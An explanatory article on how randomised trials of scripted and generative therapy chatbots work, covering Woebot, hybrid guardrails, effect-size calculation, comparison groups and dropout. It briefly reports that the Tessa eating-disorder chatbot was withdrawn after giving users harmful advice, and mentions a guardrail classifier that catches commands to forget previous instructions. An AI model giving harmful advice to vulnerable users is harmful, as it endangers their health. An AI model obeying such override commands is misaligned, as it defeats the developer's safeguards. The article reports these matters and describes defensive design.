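# What trials of scripted therapy chatbots teach about testing generative ones

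## Scripted and generative therapy chatbots, and how a trial tests them

A therapy chatbot is a program that exchanges text messages with people to relieve depression, anxiety or other psychological problems. Many teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people learn to notice distorted thoughts, question them and try out different behaviour. In a scripted chatbot, human writers compose every message in advance, and the program only chooses which one to send. A generative chatbot composes each reply during the conversation, today usually with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

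Researchers test both kinds in randomised trials, which assign people by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 trials published between January 2017 and October 2025. Of these, 31 tested scripted chatbots, which the review calls retrieval-based, and 8 tested generative ones. So most of the trial evidence on therapy chatbots concerns programs whose entire output a clinician could have read before the trial began, which is impossible with a language model. Researchers have kept the same trial designs for generative chatbots, but how much of the older evidence applies to them depends on how the programs and the trials work.

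### A message goes through a script

Woebot, a scripted chatbot that teaches CBT, is the best documented case. Its maker, Woebot Health (2024), gives the example of a user who types that they're worried their coworkers don't like them. A classifier, software that sorts text into categories, labels the message as stress or anxiety and as a relationship problem. These labels select a branch of a decision tree, a map of possible conversations in which each answer leads to a particular next step. Woebot then replies, "Sounds like you're dealing with stress or anxiety and a relationship problem", and asks whether that is right. Once the user confirms, the program moves on to an exercise for that sort of problem.

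The confirming question helps catch the classifier's occasional mistakes. Woebot Health has also suggested that users can experience even an imperfect conversation as empathic, possibly because the chatbot checks with them in this way.

Besides naming problems, Woebot's classifiers sorted moods and activities and identified replies that ignored the question, so that the program could steer the conversation back. One classifier flagged language suggesting danger, and the program then offered a list of crisis lines. At many points, though, the program needed no classifier because the user tapped one of several suggested answers. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, describe the early version as a decision tree of suggested responses that accepted free text at certain points. The tree stayed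 the same for every participant throughout the study.

According to CBS News, Woebot's writers drafted the tree's questions and answers, revised them in weekly video meetings and gave them to programmers, who turned them into code. Woebot Health says clinicians reviewed every line. For programs intended for clinical use, reviewers also rated the lines for fidelity, which is how closely the treatment delivered matches the treatment planned.

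Scripted chatbots can fail when users say things the writers did not foresee. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked student participants for the worst thing about Woebot, ten complained that it misunderstood them or couldn't handle unexpected answers, and four had got stuck in conversational loops. These faults are irritating but easy to diagnose, since a developer can find the branch where the conversation went wrong and rewrite it.

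### The same message goes through a language model

Suppose the user types the worry about coworkers into a generative chatbot instead. The program generates a new reply rather than selecting a branch with a stored one. It combines the new message with the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions, then feeds all of this text to the model. The model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next, given the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same worry typed in tomorrow may get a different reply.

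In that answer, the chatbot might ask what happened at work, offer sympathy, or recommend talking to a manager. It might also state something false with confidence, which engineers call a hallucination. The developer's instructions make some replies more likely than others but do not limit the chatbot to a list of permitted sentences.

Generative chatbots give the user more flexibility. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, write that language models can handle emotionally rich statements and long exchanges that often overwhelmed the older programs, and that they need not lead every user down the same path. Woebot Health, in the same account of its writing process, argued that rules-based systems were still better suited to healthcare. The company was selling such a system at the time, which is a reason to treat its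 preference with some caution, but not its description of how the two kinds differ.

### Hybrids

Hybrid chatbots combine the two methods, either as a scripted program that hands certain steps to a language model or as a language model made to follow a fixed session plan. Woebot Health built one and tested it against a scripted version in a two-week trial with 160 adults in the autumn of 2023. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the hybrid works.

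The session plan stayed fixed. The program first checked the user's mood. Users in a bad mood described a problem and then did an exercise in challenging negative thoughts, while users in a good mood wrote down things they were grateful for. The language model (text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones) wrote replies within that plan, and guardrails (rules and filters) checked both the users' messages and the model's replies.

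The program ran each typed message through two classifiers before sending it to the model. If the first detected an intention to harm oneself or others, the program withheld the message from the model and offered helplines. If the second detected off-topic input, such as gibberish or a command to forget previous instructions, the program steered the user back to the question. Messages that passed both checks went to the model in a prompt with rules, including not to diagnose or give medical advice. A commercial content filter screened both the prompt and the reply for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm content. Finally, the program checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words before showing it to the user.

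In one published conversation, a user wrote that the day had been stressful and then, when asked about their feelings, that they were depressed. The model combined the two statements in its reply, "It sounds like the stress of the day has left you feeling down", and asked whether that was correct. The reply follows the old script's pattern of making a guess and asking the user to confirm it, but the model generated the sentence rather than using one drafted by a writer.

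Because some chatbots are hybrids, a product's name is a poor guide to what a trial tested. Wysa, another therapy chatbot, began as a rule-based program, but Golden and Aboujaoude report that its maker now describes it as generative AI in a "deterministic framework". Sohn and colleagues classify the version tested in a 2024 trial of 68 people with arthritis or diabetes as retrieval-based. People who download Wysa today may not be getting the program used in that trial.

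### The main scripted chatbots and their decade

Besides Woebot and Wysa, two scripted chatbots with similar names come up repeatedly in this literature. Tess, from the company X2AI, offered students general emotional support by text. Tessa was meant to prevent eating disorders. Its trial, which Sohn and colleagues date to 2022, enrolled 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States later took Tessa down after it gave users harmful advice.

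The trials run from 2017 to the present. Half of the generative trials in the review appeared in 2025, but earlier ones include trials of the chatbots Elomia (2021) and XiaoNan (2022). The label "generative" therefore covers systems of very different ability. None of the trials in this review can include a model released after October 2025.

Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and is no longer available. The company emailed users in April 2025 that it would retire the app on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a trial whose participants used Woebot before the closure, also dates the withdrawal to June 2025.

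*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), published by the health news outlet STAT, reports why Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, shut it down. She blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements for marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. That trouble began before the company tried to add generative features, and adding them made it worse because the FDA had issued no guidance on how developers should test products based on language models. Golden and Aboujaoude also attribute the shutdown to a broader preference for generative systems. That is plausible as background, but it is their reading of the market, while Darcy made the decision. She may, however, have found it easier to blame a regulator than her product. Woebot, which has perhaps the best-known trial record of any scripted chatbot,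 left the market without any trial having found it harmful.

### The parts of a trial

That record began with a study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who believed it was the first randomised trial of a purely text-based therapy chatbot. The study is small and simple enough to show every part of a trial.

The researchers advertised on social media to students at a US university who felt they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. An email check left 115 people, and the researchers excluded 45 as probable bots. The remaining 70 students had an average age of 22. A computer drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each student. The 34 students with numbers below 0.5 got a link to Woebot, and the other 36 got a link to an ebook, *Depression in College Students*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups at the start. If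 students had chosen for themselves, the more motivated ones might have picked the chatbot and perhaps improved whatever they were given.

This trial had an active control, meaning that the comparison group got something to use, in this case the ebook. Many other trials use a waitlist control, a group that gets nothing during the trial and the treatment afterwards.

The Woebot group had access to the program for two weeks. Its opening messages described it as closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person, and warned that a psychologist was monitoring the conversations but not in real time. It then sent a message every day or two to start a conversation. It asked about mood and circumstances, taught CBT ideas through short videos and word games, and drew a weekly chart of the user's moods. Students checked in about 12 times on average.

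All participants filled in questionnaires online before and after the two weeks, and were paid 10 dollars each time. Two of these questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, are common in chatbot trials. Of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues collected, 23 used the PHQ-9 and 21 used the GAD-7. On the PHQ-9, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood or loss of interest. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The usual thresholds are 5 for mild depression, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way with seven questions, so its total runs from 0 to 21, and its thresholds are 5, 10 and 15.

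Of the 70 participants, 58 came back for the second round. For their main result, Fitzpatrick and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone, including dropouts, in the group they were randomly assigned to. They filled the gaps with multiple imputation, which estimates missing scores from the data participants did provide. They also adjusted the final scores for differences in the starting scores.

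In this analysis, the Woebot group finished with a mean PHQ-9 score of 11.14 and the ebook group with 13.67. If the two treatments worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 2 trials out of 100 (P = .017 in the paper's table, .01 in its abstract). Both means are still in the moderate range.

The results for anxiety were different. The mean GAD-7 score was 17.35 in the Woebot group and 16.84 in the ebook group, a difference that could easily be due to chance and, if anything, favoured the ebook. Anxiety fell in both groups among the students who completed the study, so without the ebook group, the fall would have looked like an effect of Woebot.

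A year later, *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (2018) reported a trial with 75 students from 15 US universities. It used the same ebook as the control and the same two questionnaires. One group had Tess for two weeks and another for four. Compared with the ebook group, the two-week group improved on depression, and this time both Tess groups improved on anxiety. Two trials this small can easily disagree by chance, and Tess was a different program, so the difference in their anxiety results is weak evidence about whether scripted chatbots relieve anxiety.

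### From points to an effect size

A gap of 2.53 points on the PHQ-9 is hard to compare with a gap on some other questionnaire. Researchers therefore convert such differences into an effect size, most often Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores scatter around their mean):

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{treatment}}}{SD}$$

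At the start of the Woebot trial the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores was 5.17 in the ebook group and 6.65 in the Woebot group. Pooling them means averaging their squares, weighted by group size, and taking the square root:

$$SD_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{35 \times 5.17^2 + 33 \times 6.65^2}{68}} \approx 5.9$$

Dividing 2.53 by 5.9 gives about 0.43, close to the 0.44 that Fitzpatrick and colleagues report. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) also use these thresholds in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*. Many reviews instead use Hedges' *g*, which reduces *d* slightly to correct for an upward bias in small samples. With 70 people, the correction is only about 1%.

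The choice of standard deviation matters much more. The effect would be 0.49 using only the ebook group's standard deviation and 0.38 using only the Woebot group's. It is also not quite clear how the published 0.44 was calculated. According to a footnote in the paper, it comes from the means and standard errors at the second assessment. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so multiplying the standard errors by the square roots of the full group sizes gives standard deviations of about 4.9 and 4.1, and an effect of about 0.56. This figure is probably so much higher because adjusting for starting scores removes some of the scatter, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger effect.

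Depending on these choices, the same 2.53 points can give a *d* anywhere from 0.38 to 0.56, a gap larger than many of the differences between chatbots. Recruitment also affects *d*, because a trial that admits only people with similar scores will tend to have a smaller standard deviation, and so a larger *d* for the same number of points.

Even a correctly calculated effect size depends on four parts of the trial. The first is the comparison group. The ebook taught no CBT, so the Woebot trial cannot separate the benefit of a conversation from the benefit of the material. The second is dropout, which was 31% in the ebook group and 9% in the Woebot group, a difference that can distort a result by itself. The third is the outcome measures, which were self-reports from students who knew which treatment they had received. The fourth is adverse events, which are any unwanted health events during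 a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. The Woebot program automatically sent helpline numbers to students who reported suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but sending a number does not record what happened to the student afterwards.

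## What the chatbot is compared with

Kai is a mental health chatbot that people use through WhatsApp and other messaging apps. Naor, Frenkel and Winsberg's *Improving Well-being With a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool* (2022) reports that median well-being among 2,909 users rose from 40 to 52 on a scale from 0 to 100. All three worked for the company that makes Kai, but the bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Most users came through an advertisement on social networks that invited them to test how happy they were. People are probably more likely to click on that in a bad week, and most would feel better later even without Kai. The analysis also left out anyone who filled in the questionnaire only once. Nobody can tell from these data how much of the 12-point rise came from Kai.

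Studies without a comparison group can show very large effects. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, lists one such study of a mindfulness chatbot, in which depression fell by 1.53 standard deviations. When Sohn and colleagues pooled the randomised trials, the effect on depression was *g* = 0.31. Some of that gap comes from differences in the chatbots and in how the effect was calculated, but much of it is probably improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

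A randomised trial deals with this by subtraction. Suppose that people who use a chatbot improve for five reasons: recovery that would have happened anyway (*R*), the attention of being in a study and getting regular messages (*A*), the expectation that the treatment will help (*E*), the experience of a conversation (*V*) and the therapeutic content, such as CBT exercises (*C*). Then

$$\text{measured effect} = (R + A + E + V + C) - (\text{whatever the comparison group got})$$

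The formula is a simplification because it adds the causes separately, while a good conversation may itself raise expectations. Random assignment makes *R* the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. Whether any other term cancels out depends on what the researchers gave the comparison group, so "does the chatbot work?" has no single answer. The pooled figure of 0.31 covers trials with any kind of control, so it averages the answers to several different questions.

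### Waitlists

Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist removes only *R* from the measured effect, which still includes attention, expectation, conversation and content. Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than a waitlist did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). That comparison alone cannot show whether people needed a therapy chatbot or only something that replied to them.

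Waiting may also change people in ways that make the chatbot look better than it is. Someone who expects a chatbot in four weeks has a reason to put off other remedies, and someone who signed up hoping for one may be disappointed and report worse symptoms on the next questionnaire.

### Ebooks, and a trial with four groups

An ebook gives the comparison group something to do and some reason to expect help. But it does not reply or check in, so any difference in outcomes could still come from the chatbot's conversation or the extra attention it gives. If the book teaches different material from the chatbot, as it did in the Woebot trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, the difference could also come from the content.

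A trial with several comparators shows most clearly how much the choice of comparator matters. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a generative chatbot based on PsyLLM, a language model specialised for psychological counselling. They randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to Nancy, ChatGPT, a psychoeducational ebook or a waitlist for 28 days. Negative numbers in the table mean that the Nancy group ended with lower scores than the comparison group, after adjustment for starting scores. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data.

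| Nancy against | PHQ-9 difference | *d* | GAD-7 difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −2.13 (−3.66 to −0.59) | 0.44 | −1.58 (−3.08 to −0.08) | 0.35 |
| Waitlist | −2.95 (−4.35 to −1.54) | 0.61 | −1.90 (−3.24 to −0.56) | 0.44 |
| Ebook | −5.81 (−7.23 to −4.38) | 1.10 | −3.35 (−4.70 to −2.00) | 0.74 |

The same chatbot, tested on the same people over the same four weeks, has an effect on depression of 0.44, 0.61 or 1.10, depending on what it is compared with. A company could truthfully advertise the 1.10.

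In the table, Nancy's lead over the ebook on the PHQ-9 is 5.81 points, almost twice its lead over the waitlist. This is odd, because an ebook should help a little more than nothing. It means the ebook group did 2.86 points worse than the waitlist, and judging by the widths of the intervals, chance is a poor explanation. Reading about mental health is unlikely to have made people that much more depressed. Perhaps people who had hoped for a chatbot resented getting a document, while those on the waitlist still had something to look forward to, or perhaps the groups lost different kinds of participants. Whatever the cause, about half of Nancy's lead over the ebook comes from the ebook group doing worse than people who got nothing, so the comparisons with ChatGPT and the waitlist are the ones worth quoting.

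### The same course without the replies

Researchers can test what conversation adds by keeping the content the same and removing the tailored replies. Sekizawa and colleagues did this with 1,187 adults in Japan in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*. Two groups took the same six-week online CBT course, with a 15-minute video each week and an exercise in which they wrote down a situation, their automatic thoughts and their feelings. In one version, an animated character responded with sympathy and advice that depended on what the user had written. In the other, the character kept a neutral face and offered phrases like "Uh-huh". A third group was placed on a waiting list.

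The researchers told both course groups that they would be using "the latest technology" and did not reveal which version they had, so the two groups' expectations should have been about equal. In most chatbot trials, everyone knows who got the chatbot, so the groups differ in their expectations as well as in their treatment.

The feedback did not reduce depression. Three months after the course, the mean PHQ-9 score was 7.37 with feedback, 7.17 without it and 7.86 on the waitlist. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the effect between 0.4 points of benefit and 0.8 points of harm, so a large benefit is very unlikely. The feedback did keep more people doing the weekly exercise.

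It is less clear how far this counts against conversation. Neither version of the course clearly beat the waitlist, so the feedback had little benefit to add to. About half of the participants skipped the exercise even in the first week, and those who wrote nothing got no feedback.

It also didn't test a language model, although the paper appeared in 2026 with "AI" in its title. The software used 28,718 earlier exercise records to recognise what users wrote. The ethics approval number, 20150807, suggests that the researchers planned the study in 2015, and they note that they could build such a clean control partly because the technology was still in transition. Removing the replies from a generative chatbot would leave almost nothing, unless the developers had also written a fixed course to go with it. The trial of Woebot with and without a language model made a similar but narrower comparison,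 since both groups had a chatbot and only the way it produced replies differed.

### ELIZA and the digital placebo

In a drug trial, the comparison group gets a placebo, a pill that looks like the real one but lacks the active substance. A digital placebo is a program that offers the same attention and raises the same expectations as the treatment but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. So and colleagues worry that language technology in therapy programs might act as an "active placebo" by making users expect more.

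A few researchers compared scripted chatbots with ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA searches for keywords and turns the user's own statements into questions. If someone types that they are unhappy, it may respond with a question about how long they have been unhappy. It doesn't teach skills or follow a plan for the session.

Bird and colleagues (2018) used ELIZA as the control for MYLO, a scripted chatbot that asks questions to help people think through a long-standing problem. Sohn and colleagues report that 171 students in the United Kingdom took part and that outcomes were measured immediately after use. Distress fell in both groups, and MYLO did no better than ELIZA.

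This result has two possible explanations. Typing out a problem and answering questions about it may help, and a program from the 1960s may prompt people to do that as well as a newer one. Or both programs may have had no effect, and people may just feel less distressed about a problem half an hour after they were asked to dwell on it. An ELIZA control cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a third group that got no program would have helped to do so.

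Eltahawy and colleagues compared Woebot with ELIZA, journaling and psychoeducation. People who keep a journal write about their feelings but get no reply. People who read psychoeducational material get information but don't write or converse. If Woebot and ELIZA both beat journaling, the replies probably matter, and if Woebot also beats ELIZA, the CBT probably matters too. However, each extra group leaves fewer people in the others, which makes real differences harder to detect.

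ELIZA is also an imperfect placebo because, while a placebo pill can look exactly like the real one, a user who has just been asked the same question three times knows that the program is poor. People in the control group then expect less improvement, which may account for some of the treatment's advantage. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone, after a first session, how much they expect to improve. If the two groups give similar answers, the placebo has controlled for expectation.

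Generative chatbots make the problem harder. A developer could instruct a language model to talk only about films, but participants who came for help with depression would soon notice. Telling it to be warm and attentive while avoiding therapy techniques would be convincing, but warmth and attention may be much of what helps. Researchers need to decide what the active ingredient is before they can build a good placebo, and for chatbots that is still in dispute.

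### ChatGPT as the control

Many researchers would now use ChatGPT as the comparison. It holds a fluent conversation, and people can talk to it about anything. It was also trained on a great deal of text about therapy and will explain CBT to anyone who asks, so it is not a placebo. A trial that compares a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT therefore measures the effect of whatever the therapy chatbot's makers added, such as special training, instructions or a session plan. That is very useful to know for someone deciding whether to pay for a therapy app.

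*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatMind, a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, a short treatment in which people look for small steps to improve their situation. The analysis covers 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, 44 of them were to have nine structured sessions with ChatMind, and 60 were to have nine conversations about whatever was bothering them with ChatGPT, then running mostly on GPT-4o. The other 43 only filled in the questionnaires. Everyone got access to ChatMind afterwards, so these 43 were in effect a waitlist group.

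On the PHQ-9, the ChatMind group improved by 2.67 points more than the people who got nothing (*d* = −0.47), and the ChatGPT group by 2.47 points more (*d* = −0.44). Negative values of *d* mean fewer symptoms. Neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points on the PHQ-9 (*d* = −0.03).

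The trial is far too small to show that a therapy chatbot is no better than ChatGPT. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two chatbots runs from −0.46 to 0.39, which means ChatMind could be anywhere from 2.6 points better than ChatGPT to 2.2 points worse. Its advantage over ChatGPT could therefore be nearly as large as the advantage it showed over no intervention.

Failing to find a difference is not the same as finding that there isn't one. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide before the trial how large a difference would matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. Suppose they choose a margin of *d* = 0.2 in either direction and the two chatbots really are equally good. For an 80% chance of success, with the usual 5% error rate for each side of the margin, a simple comparison of final scores needs about this many people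 in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 428$$

That number doesn't allow for dropout. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce it somewhat, but not to 44 and 60. Kuta and colleagues called the trial a pilot and did not aim to show equivalence. They calculated its size by assuming an effect of *d* = 1.24, taken from a trial of therapy with human therapists.

The two groups may also have received different doses. According to the paper, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group. But the researchers counted ChatMind sessions through a promotional code and ChatGPT sessions through users' own weekly confirmations, so I would not rely much on this comparison.

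Expectation is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The participants already viewed AI favourably, with an average attitude of 3.05 on a four-point scale, and some of them came from another app owned by ChatMind's parent company. Such people may well feel better after being given any chatbot and worse if they are given none. This would produce the trial's results, in which both chatbot groups did better than the untreated group and differed little from each other.

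Zhu and colleagues did find a difference, with Nancy ahead of ChatGPT by *d* = 0.44 on depression. The two trials are compatible, because an advantage of 0.44 lies just inside the smaller trial's interval. The Nancy trial is the better evidence because it had about 125 people in each group, though its interval runs from a trivial advantage of 0.59 points to a substantial one of 3.66. Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT as about equally empathic, so a warmer manner probably does not explain Nancy's lead.

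Another drawback of ChatGPT as a control is that, unlike ELIZA, it keeps changing. OpenAI replaces the underlying model every few months, so a comparison with GPT-4o in the winter of 2024 may not hold for its successors.

### Human therapists

Human therapy differs from a chatbot in many ways at once. A person delivers it, the sessions happen at fixed times, and the techniques may differ too. A trial comparing the two therefore cannot isolate the effect of any one component, but it can help a clinic decide which service to offer, provided that the human therapy works.

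That condition is a problem for the largest trial of this kind. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, a 2026 article in JAMA Network Open by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, describes how 995 distressed university students in Israel were assigned to 12 weeks of Kai, group therapy or a waitlist. The Kai group's anxiety fell by 2.17 points more on the GAD-7 than the therapy group's. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that, among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of the Kai group no longer had them at the end, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist.

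Kai's lead over the waitlist, however, was 2.15 points, so group therapy and the waitlist had almost the same result. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, confirms that they did not differ significantly on anxiety. Outperforming group therapy on anxiety in this trial therefore means no more than outperforming a waitlist. Established treatments are useful comparators because earlier research has found that they work, but they also have to work in the trial itself.

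It is not known why the groups did so little for anxiety. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists 20 participants per group, which is large for a 90-minute session. Students took part for course credit. Shoshani, the lead author, suggests that a weekly group may not have been enough during a long period of national stress. She also told HCPLive that she would not describe AI as "better than therapy". The groups did better on other outcomes. Kai and group therapy did not differ on depression after adjustment, and group therapy was, by subtraction, 3.44 points ahead of the waitlist on well-being.

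Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, so the trial's records matter more than usual, and they are inconsistent. The registration dates from 12 May 2025, two days after the first enrolment date in the same entry and six weeks after the start date in the article. It lists substance use as a primary outcome, but the article's abstract does not. These problems don't overturn a difference of two points among 995 people, but independent researchers should repeat the trial. The entry also describes a second experiment with individual counselling as the comparator, which would be a harder test.

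It is difficult to establish whether Kai is a generative chatbot. Naor and colleagues (2022) described set morning, noon and evening routines of journaling prompts and exercises, but did not explain how the program composed its replies. The trial protocol from Reichman University (2025) refers to "natural language processing", a term that covers both simple classifiers and language models. The clearest statement is on The ZMI Podcasts' page for an interview with Kai's chief executive, which describes a combination of generative AI and a human clinical team. In 2025, Kai therefore most likely combined generated conversation with prewritten exercises. The trial tested Kai together with its human support team, which, according to a press release on EurekAlert!, is available around the clock and receives an alert when the system detects acute distress.

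*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes an earlier trial in which four weeks of Woebot, a scripted chatbot, were "noninferior" to a clinician-led CBT group, meaning not worse by more than an acceptable margin. The review also notes that the trial reported no significance testing. Similar averages in two groups show very little without a margin and a confidence interval to compare with it, and the same is true of ChatMind's near-tie with ChatGPT.

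### When people on the waitlist have ChatGPT

Students on the waitlist in a chatbot trial can now use ChatGPT while they wait, whereas in 2017 they had few other chatbots to turn to. If they use it, the comparison group gets something like the treatment, which trialists call contamination.

If general chatbots help, contamination makes the therapy chatbot look worse than it is. Suppose that a share *p* of the waitlist talks to a general chatbot about their problems, that each of them gains *b* points on average, and that nobody in the treatment group does the same. Then

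$$\text{measured effect} = \text{effect against no chatbot at all} - p \times b$$

Kuta and colleagues report an effect of 2.67 points for ChatMind and 2.47 for ChatGPT. If 40% of a waitlist used ChatGPT as the trial's ChatGPT group did, ChatMind's measured effect would fall by about one point, to 1.68, and *d* would fall from 0.47 to about 0.30. The drop would be much smaller with the Nancy trial's figures, because ChatGPT's lead over the waitlist there was only about 0.8 points. But that waitlist may also have been contaminated, which would make ChatGPT's lead look smaller than it was.

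The bias can also favor the therapy chatbot. If talking to a general chatbot makes some people worse, a waitlist group that uses one does worse than a waitlist group that doesn't, and the therapy chatbot looks better. If people in the treatment group also keep using ChatGPT, some of the bias cancels out.

Kuta and colleagues told their no-treatment group not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the three weeks. Such an instruction is easy to give, but it doesn't show how many people obeyed. It may also introduce bias, because people who normally confide in ChatGPT lose a source of support, and if they get worse, the treatment looks better. The Kai trial's registration excluded students who were in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication, but set no such rule about chatbots.

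Researchers can easily measure the problem by asking participants in every group, before the trial and then every week, whether they have talked to a chatbot about their feelings, which one and how often. Some participants may agree to share usage records, which are more reliable than memory. This gives *p*. A trial with a ChatGPT group, like those of Kuta and Zhu, also gives an estimate of *b*, and the two together show roughly how far off the waitlist result is. Researchers should not compare the people on the waitlist who used ChatGPT with those who didn't. People probably turn to a chatbot when they feel worst, so ChatGPT could look harmful even if it helped.

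Some trials may not need the correction. A health service deciding whether to buy a therapy chatbot wants to know what it would add for patients who already have ChatGPT on their phones, so the right comparison is a waitlist whose members live as they normally would. A result measured against that waitlist shouldn't be set beside Woebot's from 2017, because people on a waitlist then were much closer to getting nothing.

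## Who drops out, who stops using the chatbot, and how this changes results

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable as people leave the study or the chatbot. Study dropout, also called attrition, means that a participant doesn't complete the final assessment, so the researchers never learn how that person fared. Disengagement means that a participant stops using the chatbot. Either can happen without the other. A student might delete the app in the second week but still fill in every survey, or chat every evening but ignore the researchers' emails.

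Disengagement dilutes the measured effect. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, 12 of 30 participants never used the chatbot at all. An intention-to-treat analysis of a randomised trial would keep such people in the chatbot group. If a share *u* of the group uses the chatbot, each user gains *b* points from it and the others gain nothing, then

$$\text{measured effect} = u \times b$$

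If 18 of the 30 people offered a chatbot used it and got 5 points of relief, and the other 12 got none, the trial would show an average effect of 3 points. That is the right figure for a clinic that wants to know the effect of offering the chatbot to everyone, but it underestimates the benefit to someone who is sure to use it.

Study dropout is harder to deal with because it can bias the result in either direction, by an amount nobody can measure. The risk is greatest when one group loses more people than the other (differential dropout).

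### Dropout in 41 trials

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials found by June 2022. Of these, 29 tested rule-based programs and 12 tested programs with some form of AI, such as natural language processing. ChatGPT came out five months after the search, so the results are almost entirely about older technology.

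On average, 21.8% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out. The figure was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones, but the confidence intervals overlap (10% to 28% and 20% to 34%), so it is plausible but not established that longer trials lose more people. Five of the short trials lost nobody from the chatbot group, while another lost 71%. Small trials with high dropout seem to be missing from the published record, which would make the short-trial average too low.

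Chatbot groups lost somewhat more people than control groups, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.48). The paper calls this a log odds ratio, but it must be a plain odds ratio because the paper compares it with 1, the value for "no difference" on the ordinary scale. At this ratio, if 18% of a control group drops out, about 22% of the chatbot group does.

Dropout also depends on the control group. In the shorter trials, the odds of dropping out were 1.52 times as high with a chatbot as on a waitlist, but about equal (odds ratio 0.96) when the control group had something to use. This is probably partly because people on a waitlist had to stay to get the chatbot, while the chatbot group got it on the first day. Students given an ebook had nothing to wait for, which may be why the 2017 Woebot trial went so strongly against the overall pattern, with 31% dropout in the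 ebook group and 9% in the Woebot group.

Jabir and colleagues recommend that future chatbots include human support and symptom tracking, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The table shows average dropout in the chatbot groups of trials with and without each feature.

| Feature | Up to 8 weeks | Over 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | 19.1% and 9.9% | 18.7% and 32.5% |
| Symptom tracker | 17.8% and 18.2% | 16.4% and 33.5% |
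| Option to enrol in person | 9.7% and 26.6% | 21.3% and 30.2% |
| Mindfulness content | 30.2% and 8.7% | 23.9% and 34.4% |

Human support and symptom tracking were associated with lower dropout only in the longer trials, and neither difference remained significant when the reviewers pooled all 41 trials. The figures for human support are also unreliable. For the longer trials, the paper's text gives 20.4% and 33.3% instead. Of the 26 shorter trials, 23 had no human support, so the average dropout for those 23 should be close to the overall 18.1% and can't be 9.9%, which means the labels for trials with and without support are probably swapped.

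Remote enrolment is a more plausible cause of dropout. Trials that enrolled people only remotely lost 28.4% of their participants, compared with 15.0% in trials where people could enrol in person. The difference was significant only in the pooled analysis, but it was in the same direction in short and long trials, and meeting a researcher may well make people feel more committed.

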